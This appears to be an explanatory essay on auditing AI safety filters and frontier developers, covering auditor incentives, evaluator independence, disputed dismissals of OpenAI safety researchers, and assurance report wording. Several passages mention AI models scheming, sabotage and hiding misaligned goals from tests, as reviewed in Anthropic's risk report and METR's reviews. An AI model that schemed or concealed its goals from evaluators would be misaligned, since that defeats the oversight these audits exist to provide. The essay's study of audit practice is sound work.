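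Bias can also affect which results the auditor double-checks. An auditor may look for a mistake in the set-up if the block rate is surprisingly low, but write the report without checking if it is the expected 98%. Over many audits, mistakes that hurt vendors get corrected more often than mistakes that help them. Anthropic's survey of its staff had a similar weakness, because the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

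Penalties can deter an auditor from lying, but they do little about unconscious bias. Written rules for marking ambiguous outcomes work better, particularly if the parties agree on them before the test. The auditor can also have two people mark the 30 outcomes without knowing which company made the filter or who is paying for the audit. If they consistently mark more harshly than the auditor, the auditor has a bias to correct, whatever its cause.

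A vendor can get a flattering report even if every auditor is honest and unbiased. Suppose five firms grade slightly differently, so the block rates they would report vary around 96.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If a vendor hires all five and publishes only the highest result, that result will be about 97.1% on average. If the vendor already knows which firm grades most leniently, it needs to pay for only one audit. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public register of every audit a vendor commissions, including those it abandons, would make such shopping visible.

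### Audits by the company, a customer or an outsider

A company can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, hire an outside provider, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues compare these arrangements for frontier AI developers, relying mainly on professional standards and earlier research.

In-house auditors stay long enough to see whether a fix lasts, and they can read sensitive material without taking it outside the company's secure systems. They gain some independence when they report to the board and their pay and promotion don't depend on a model's release. But outsiders may still regard their work as the company assessing itself. Recruitment is also difficult because the people who know enough to audit a developer's safety tests may be the ones who recently designed them. Gomez and colleagues warn that this can compromise independence unless the company imposes a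 cooling-off period before someone audits their old team's work.

An outside provider can start sooner and has seen how other companies handle the same problems. But it may know less about the technology, and the company must either share secrets with it or restrict what it can examine. Its independence also depends on what else it sells. A firm that advises the filter's vendor on safety and later audits the filter may end up judging its own advice, and it could lose the advisory work too if its report is harsh.

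Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company plans the audits and brings in specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a mixed model and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

The table extends the comparison to an audit by a customer and to an outside audit that the vendor commissions for publication.

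| | Internal audit | Customer's audit | Outside audit that the vendor commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, including abandoned runs | Whatever the customer can negotiate, usually much less | Whatever the vendor agrees to share |
| Expertise | Knows the filter well, but may lack audit experience | Knows how its own users behave, but may lack specialists | Knows audit methods and other companies' systems, but has to learn this one |
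| Incentive | Works for a company that wants to sell the filter | Loses money if it buys a filter that fails | Wants the vendor to hire it again |
| Credibility | Weak with outsiders unless someone else checks the work | Strong with that customer, but other buyers may never see the report | Depends on the terms and on what else the firm sells to the vendor |

The customer has the best incentive of the three, but it isn't perfect. A purchasing manager who has promised to launch the assistant in March may not welcome a report that delays it. A customer that wants a discount has a reason to exaggerate the filter's faults. More seriously, the customer bears only some of the harm when the filter fails. If someone uses the assistant to help make a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never bought anything from either company. A customer therefore has good reason to check how often the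 filter blocks harmless requests, because that annoys its own users, but it may care too little about rare failures that hurt strangers.

### What AI evaluators depend on

Some of the best-known outside evaluators of AI models avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from developers. METR gets most of its income from foundations and individual donors, and a small part from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

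METR uses "significant free tokens" from the developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Those for the Hugging Face investigation were worth $400,000. If OpenAI stopped providing free tokens, METR could ask its donors for money to buy them, at least for models that are on sale. But donors can't give METR access to unreleased models or to OpenAI's internal records. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason not to annoy that developer, even if it receives no payment.

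Donations could also bias an evaluator, in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. METR says its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and people who donate for that purpose may be more interested in evidence of danger than in evidence of safety. However, METR has agreed with Anthropic more than once that a particular risk was low, so any such pressure has not made it call every model dangerous.

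Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes similar terms for another non-profit evaluator. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. This screening is reasonable, but the approval requirement gives OpenAI a veto over who assesses it.

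Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Since the pilot starts in early December, Transluce may well be writing its first report while negotiating access for the fuller assessment. Two terms reduce the pressure this puts on Transluce. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is still part of the wider OpenAI organisation, however.

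Apollo Research has a closer working relationship with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the new assessment builds on earlier work in which the two organizations tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems, and Apollo has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models. But if Apollo now has to assess safeguards that its own research helped shape, it faces the same difficulty as an internal auditor checking their former team. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher on its website, and an evaluator that sells products needs to disclose whether the company it is assessing is a customer.

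A developer might want to buy its assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Declining such an offer is some evidence of independence, but investors in a small company may hope for another. A financial auditor would struggle to persuade anyone that it was independent if its client had recently tried to buy it.

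Evaluators and developers also compete for the same people. In a forum post about METR's finances, elizabethbarnes explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, because judging the companies' increasingly complicated safety arguments requires up-to-date knowledge of how they train models. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI later has a personal reason to avoid criticizing it, even if the evaluator's employer has none.

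Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and audit roles. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilot. But a long ban on joining a developer would make a job at an evaluator less attractive, and evaluators already struggle to match developers' pay. A narrower rule would deter fewer candidates. It could stop people from assessing a company while they are discussing a job there, and stop former employees from assessing their own work.

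### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company also employs most of the people an auditor needs to talk to. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

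Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that nobody had explained which communication was at fault and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

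Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

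The three also published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They urged the company not to use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its partnerships with outside assessors.

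OpenAI rejected this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

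Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. OpenAI has given no details of the breach and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The former employees have described what the company told them, but they may not know everything its investigation found. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers. Their belief is stronger evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

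In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The researchers Korbak and Balesni had worried, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but so far it has not.

The dismissals can weaken later audits whichever account is true. An engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a weekend now also knows that OpenAI dismissed the main contact for an outside investigation, who says he lost his job over how he talked to the investigators. If the engineer can't tell which conversations the company allows, it is safest to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules about what employees may tell an assessor. But if the rules require the company's approval for every conversation, as those for Apollo largely do, the assessor will still hear mostly from people who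 have nothing awkward to report.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

A common fund would stop the auditor's income from depending on the vendor's satisfaction. Each vendor would pay into the fund in proportion to its sales, and the fund would pay auditors a fixed fee for each audit, whatever they found. The fee has to cover careful work, because an auditor on a low fixed fee can earn more by doing less. If the vendors elect the fund's managers, they could together favour lenient auditors without any single vendor needing to put pressure on anyone. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company explored urgently, which suggests they don't consider the choice among them settled. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments and would benefit from better funding.

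Buyers could set up a smaller fund without waiting for a regulator. If 30 companies are considering the same filter, each could pay $2,000 towards one $60,000 audit and receive the full report. They would avoid 30 shallow audits, and the vendor would have more reason to open its records to a group than to one small customer. Insurers might also pay, since those that cover losses from the filter's failures will lose money if they rely on a flattering report. But insurers, like customers, have an incentive to look only for the failures they would have to pay for.

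A regulator could also assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors couldn't win more work by pleasing developers. Random assignment works if any firm on the list can do the audit. That is plausible for re-running a filter test, but much less so for investigating whether a frontier model hides its intentions, which few organisations can do. Developers would also need a right to reject an auditor for security reasons. To prevent them from using this right to choose their auditor, the regulator should require them to give it a reason and accept the next firm drawn.

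Neither reform gives the auditor access. A developer that can't choose or pay its auditor can still be slow to answer questions, approve only some of its staff for interviews, or refuse to share unreleased models. Most evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026 depend on the developer more for access than for money. Reducing that dependence would take either contracts that commit the developer for several years or a legal duty to co-operate.

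Rotation, in which a company has to change its auditor every few years, limits how close the two can become. It also gives the old auditor a reason to be careful, because a successor will soon read the same records. But each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. A new team every year would keep making beginners' mistakes, like the one the Hugging Face investigators caught only on their third visit. Replacing the lead auditor while keeping some of the team would preserve more knowledge.

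Using a different organisation may also bring in less fresh judgement than it seems to, because the field is small. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation as the researcher from Redwood Research, and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff.

Accreditation would set a minimum standard of competence. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates, with endorsements for specialities, and some means of holding auditors to account. A certificate would help the filter's buyer avoid an auditor who doesn't understand the statistics of a re-run. But it wouldn't stop a competent auditor from favouring a client they want to keep, unless someone could revoke the certificate.

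For that, somebody has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke accreditation. The most direct check is to apply reperformance to the auditor, by having a second team re-run a random sample of the auditor's own tests. Suppose a flattering report is worth G to the auditor, a second team re-runs a share q of all reports, a re-run exposes a false report with probability d, and exposure costs the auditor L. Lying is then a bad bet if

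q × d × L > G.

If the second team re-runs one report in five and exposes four in five of the false ones it tests, the auditor's loss from exposure (L) has to be more than 6.25 times its gain from lying (G) to deter it. For an auditor who lies to keep a $60,000 contract, exposure would have to cost more than $375,000. Losing that contract wouldn't be enough, but losing accreditation, and with it every other client, might be.

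Repeated checks can also reveal a bias too small to see in any one audit, including a bias the auditor doesn't know about. When two teams each send 1,000 separate requests to a filter with a miss rate of about 2.7%, chance alone makes their results differ by roughly 0.7 percentage points. An auditor who understates the miss rate by half a point would therefore look normal in a single re-run. But if a second team re-runs 25 of that auditor's tests, chance shifts the average difference by only about 0.14 points, so a half-point bias is easy to detect.

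Such checks suit markets with many similar tests, such as tests of commercial filters. They are much harder to apply to frontier models, which may get only a few assessments a year, each using different methods. The second team would also need the same access as the first, and the developer may have changed the model or shut it down by then. In those cases the second team can still re-score stored transcripts if the first auditor was allowed to keep them or the developer has to preserve them.

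## What an audit report can say

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report. Even an independent auditor with good access can mislead them by writing that it has "verified" a filter when it only repeated one test. Accountants reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what wording a report can use for a given amount of work. Their standards also cover non-financial subjects, so an auditor can apply them to the filter.

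### Findings without an opinion

In an agreed-upon procedures report, the auditor lists what it did and what it found, and leaves the conclusions to the reader. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for such reports in *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The standard's examples include checking passenger numbers for an aviation authority and watching someone destroy counterfeit goods.

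For the filter, the auditor could write: "On 3 June 2026 we sent the vendor's 1,000 requests to version 4.2 of the filter at its default sensitivity. It blocked 972 and let 28 through." The auditor couldn't add that the filter works. The auditor would also have to state that it takes no position on whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters to report. The IAASB warns against "we certify" and "we verify" because they imply an opinion, and against "significant" because readers interpret it in different ways. The word "test" is also too vague unless the auditor explains what it did.

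The IAASB also expects different auditors who follow the same procedures to get equivalent results. Tests of a filter that sometimes blocks a borderline request and sometimes allows it won't quite meet that expectation, so the auditor should give the date and count of each run instead of presenting one block rate as a fixed property.

Under the American standard, the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who specify the procedures take responsibility for whether those procedures are sufficient, because they best understand their own needs. That suits a buyer whose staff can judge whether the 1,000 requests are a sufficient test, but not a member of the public who finds the report on the vendor's website.

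The IAASB requires an auditor to turn the work down if it knows that the procedures don't suit their purpose, for instance because the vendor chose easy requests to sway buyers. But the international ethics code for accountants doesn't require independence for this kind of work. The report must state whether any independence requirement applied, so readers can check.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

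A buyer who wants the auditor's own judgement needs an assurance engagement. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether it found anything that made it believe the claim was materially wrong.

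| Form of report | What the auditor could write about the filter | Who decides whether the work was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We sent these 1,000 requests, and the filter blocked 972." | The client and other readers |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the vendor's claim is materially misstated." | The auditor, at a higher risk of error |
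| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the vendor's claim is fairly stated in all material respects." | The auditor, at an acceptably low risk of error |

A limited assurance conclusion can sound more reassuring than it is, because an auditor may find no problems simply by doing little testing. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, an auditor who sends only 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no misses. The IAASB requires enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, but it allows any level from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore sign the same conclusion after doing very different amounts of work, and readers can see the difference only if the report describes the procedures.

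The IAASB adds that a wrong conclusion can sometimes be so harmful that only reasonable assurance is meaningful. An audit of a filter meant to stop requests about weapons is probably such a case.

If an auditor sets out to give reasonable assurance but can't get enough evidence, it isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. If a vendor refuses to hand over logs the auditor needs, for example, the auditor has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw if the law allows. Without this rule, a vendor could obstruct the audit and still receive a limited-assurance report with an unqualified conclusion.

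Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. An auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the block rate, but "reasonable assurance" also covers judgements about whether the logs are genuine, whether the tested filter is the one the vendor named, and whether anything important is missing.

### One date or a whole period

Business customers of cloud services often ask for a SOC 2 report, a format developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a stated date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually several months, and lists the tests performed and their results.

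Suppose the filter's vendor requires two engineers to approve any change to its sensitivity. A Type 1 auditor could confirm that this rule existed and made sense on 30 June. A Type 2 auditor would also pick changes made between January and June and look for both approvals, and might therefore find that someone switched the filter off for a week in March.

A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A vendor can get a clean Type 2 report without anyone measuring how many harmful requests its filter stops. Buyers who also want evidence of how well the filter works need to ask for a test of it, run with the settings recorded as live in the company's change records.

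### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks, among other things, whether the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, chooses controls and reviews how well they work. It then issues a certificate that names the activities it covers.

This certificate means an outside body found that the vendor's management system met the standard within the stated scope. It doesn't establish that the filter blocks 98% of harmful requests, or any other share. In principle, the vendor could set a target of 90%, measure honestly, miss the target, record the shortfall, plan an improvement and keep its certificate.

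The certificate is still relevant to the earlier re-run, where the vendor's testers had raised the sensitivity without recording it, because a company that keeps proper records of its tests is less likely to make that mistake. This gives a buyer reason to expect better evidence about the filter in future, but the buyer still has to obtain that evidence. The buyer should also read the scope, because the certificate might cover a different product.

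### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for developers of the most capable AI. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much of the company the auditor examines and how much the auditor still takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an interface, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that it has disclosed the relevant systems | $300,000–600,000 |
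| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, incident information, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, and the authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
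| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independently chosen teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The scope of an audit widens with the auditor's access. An AAL-1 auditor examines one system and the decisions about it. At AAL-2 the auditor looks at company practices more broadly, and at AAL-3 everything the company does is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

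Reperformance begins at AAL-2, where the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the deployed one. An AAL-1 auditor mainly runs its own tests for dangerous abilities. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is only limited evidence that it can't.

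Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that have recently produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year with some investment. They tentatively estimated that AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

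Practice was well behind this in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, and companies didn't ask them to update their one-off assessments when the system changed. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal systems, but that level also depends on how much the assessors check directly.

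The names of the levels can cause confusion in two ways. Accountants also use the term "limited assurance", but according to the paper that defines the levels, AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. The level also describes how much confidence the audit provides in its conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a customer who reads "audited at AAL-3" also needs to know what the auditor concluded.

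#### Cost, auditors and false comfort

Even an AAL-1 audit would cost five to ten times as much as the $60,000 audit in the filter example. Brundage and colleagues don't propose these levels for companies that only build on other people's models, so a small filter vendor wouldn't face that cost. But they think an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. For frontier developers, they expect automation to reduce costs, but admit that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more thorough checks. The scale doesn't show when a more expensive level is worth it, so someone has to weigh the extra cost against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do.

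The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money, partly because many of the people with the right knowledge own shares in the companies they would examine. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct stakes, allowing other team members to hold them if they disclose them, and training academic researchers to do part of the work. It also warns that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting. If a law required AAL-2 audits for every developer next year, many of the audits labeled AAL-2 could well meet only the AAL-1 standard.

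Small auditors may also refuse the riskiest work, since a developer whose share price falls after an unfavorable report could sue them. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. They want it to be narrow and conditional, because overly broad protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm that the audit should have caught.

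The authors seem most concerned that audits will reassure people who should still be worried. Financial auditors call part of this problem the "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Companies may also learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer. The paper proposes that every report state its assurance level, exclusions and reservations, and that the report's conclusions lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. These measures would help careful readers. But financial audit reports already describe their limits and the gap has persisted, so there isn't much reason to expect caveats alone to close it for AI.

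### One risk report, two reviews

An audit report also has to identify exactly what the auditor examined. In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised its report. METR then published two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first covers the 11 February version of Anthropic's report, and the second covers the 3 March version.

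In both reviews, METR agreed overall that the risk was very low but not negligible. In the second, it dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

One of the changes concerned Anthropic's claim that its training practices were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own. In the February version, Anthropic argued mainly that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, gave little reason to expect such goals. METR objected that such goals could also come from other stages of training. It rated the reasoning as having a significant issue and "mostly" agreed with the claim. For the March version, METR rated the reasoning sufficient and agreed outright, although Opus 4.6 had not changed.

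The claim that "METR endorsed Anthropic's reasoning about training" would therefore be true of only one of the two versions. When METR (2026) published the reviews, it expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the March version in content, though perhaps not in exact wording. It promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinions. It recommended that people read the February review, which covers the report as METR first received it. An auditor can prevent most of this confusion by giving the date and hash of the document it examined, as with the filter's files.

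The date of the auditor's evidence matters too. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents, evidence that was not available on the day of release. METR's review of the February version also repeated Anthropic's miscount of its own staff survey. The miscount came to light only that April, in METR's review of the report on automated research. Auditors can repeat a company's mistake in good faith, but a dated report at least lets readers see what the auditor knew at the time.

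The two reviews also show how to report disagreement well. For each claim, METR separately rated the information, the reasoning and its own agreement. In both reviews it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. A summary that gave only the overall "agree" would have omitted the most important reservation. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less.

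### What the law asks for

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a detailed audit duty that lawmakers could adapt for AI. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A 2024 Commission regulation requires reasonable assurance. Auditors give a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations and later publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024, and several of the overall opinions were negative, so auditors do sometimes fail the platforms that pay them. However, readers can't tell from the overall opinion alone how many obligations a platform failed.

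The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, requires less of developers who sign it. Signing is voluntary and is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks commit to having independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators produce test results, which is closer to robustness work than to giving an opinion on whether the developer's safety claims are true.

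Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A legal defence makes the wording of a certificate much more important, because a court might accept a statement about one version of a model as a defence for the next version.

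A requirement for annual audits also leaves open which standard the auditor should use. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing AI rules contain few substantive safety standards and generally require companies only to have some kind of safety policy. If the auditor checks a company only against its own policy, a vendor that promises its filter will block 90% of harmful requests passes if it blocks 91%, while a vendor that promises 99% fails if it blocks 98%. Readers need to see the criterion next to the conclusion, because those who see only the pass or fail may choose the worse filter.

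The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment, rather than the fine a platform risks by skipping its audit under the Digital Services Act. A report commissioned under the accord could still be rigorous, but readers would have to judge that from the report's scope, criteria and assurance level.

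### An opinion on the filter

In the earlier re-execution, the buyer's auditor tested whether the filter blocks at least 97% of the vendor's 1,000 requests at its default sensitivity. The filter let 28 through, two fewer than the limit of 30. That margin is too small to support an opinion about the filter's usual performance. Ten requests changed outcome between the two runs by chance, which implies that the number let through typically varies by about two from run to run (the square root of half the chance changes, or √5).

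Suppose the auditor therefore sends the whole set four more times, and the five runs average 28 misses. Averaging reduces the typical error to about one miss, so the auditor can now give reasonable assurance about this narrow claim. It could write:

> Between 3 and 7 June 2026, we sent the vendor's 1,000 harmful requests to version 4.2 of the filter five times, at its default sensitivity, and it blocked an average of 97.2%. In our opinion, this version at this setting blocks at least 97% of these requests on average. The vendor's published figure of 98% came from a stricter setting and does not describe the default. We did not examine other requests, attempts to get around the filter, whether it blocks harmless requests, or how it performs in live use, and we give no opinion on them.

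The rest of the report would name the model behind the filter, the marking rules, who paid, and the changes after which nobody should rely on the opinion. A marketing department might prefer this version:

> We independently verified that the vendor's filter is safe and blocks 98% of harmful requests. We found no way around it. Companies can rely on it to protect their AI assistants.

| Words in the second version | Where they exceed the evidence |
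|---|---|
| "the vendor's filter" | The auditor tested version 4.2 at one sensitivity, and the vendor may replace it next month |
| "is safe" | Nobody set a criterion for safety, and a block rate on one list couldn't meet one |
| "98%" | The auditor measured 97.2% at the default setting |
| "of harmful requests" | The vendor chose the 1,000 requests, and the auditor has no evidence that they resemble what users send |
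| "found no way around it" | The auditor never looked for one, and 28 requests got through on average anyway |
| "Companies can rely on it" | Other companies' assistants may accept files or languages that the test left out |
| "protect their AI assistants" | The auditor didn't check whether the filter stays switched on in live use |

Only the word "independently" might be accurate, if the auditor has no stake in the result. A vendor may prefer the second version, but the auditor's contract can require the vendor to quote the opinion in full or not at all.
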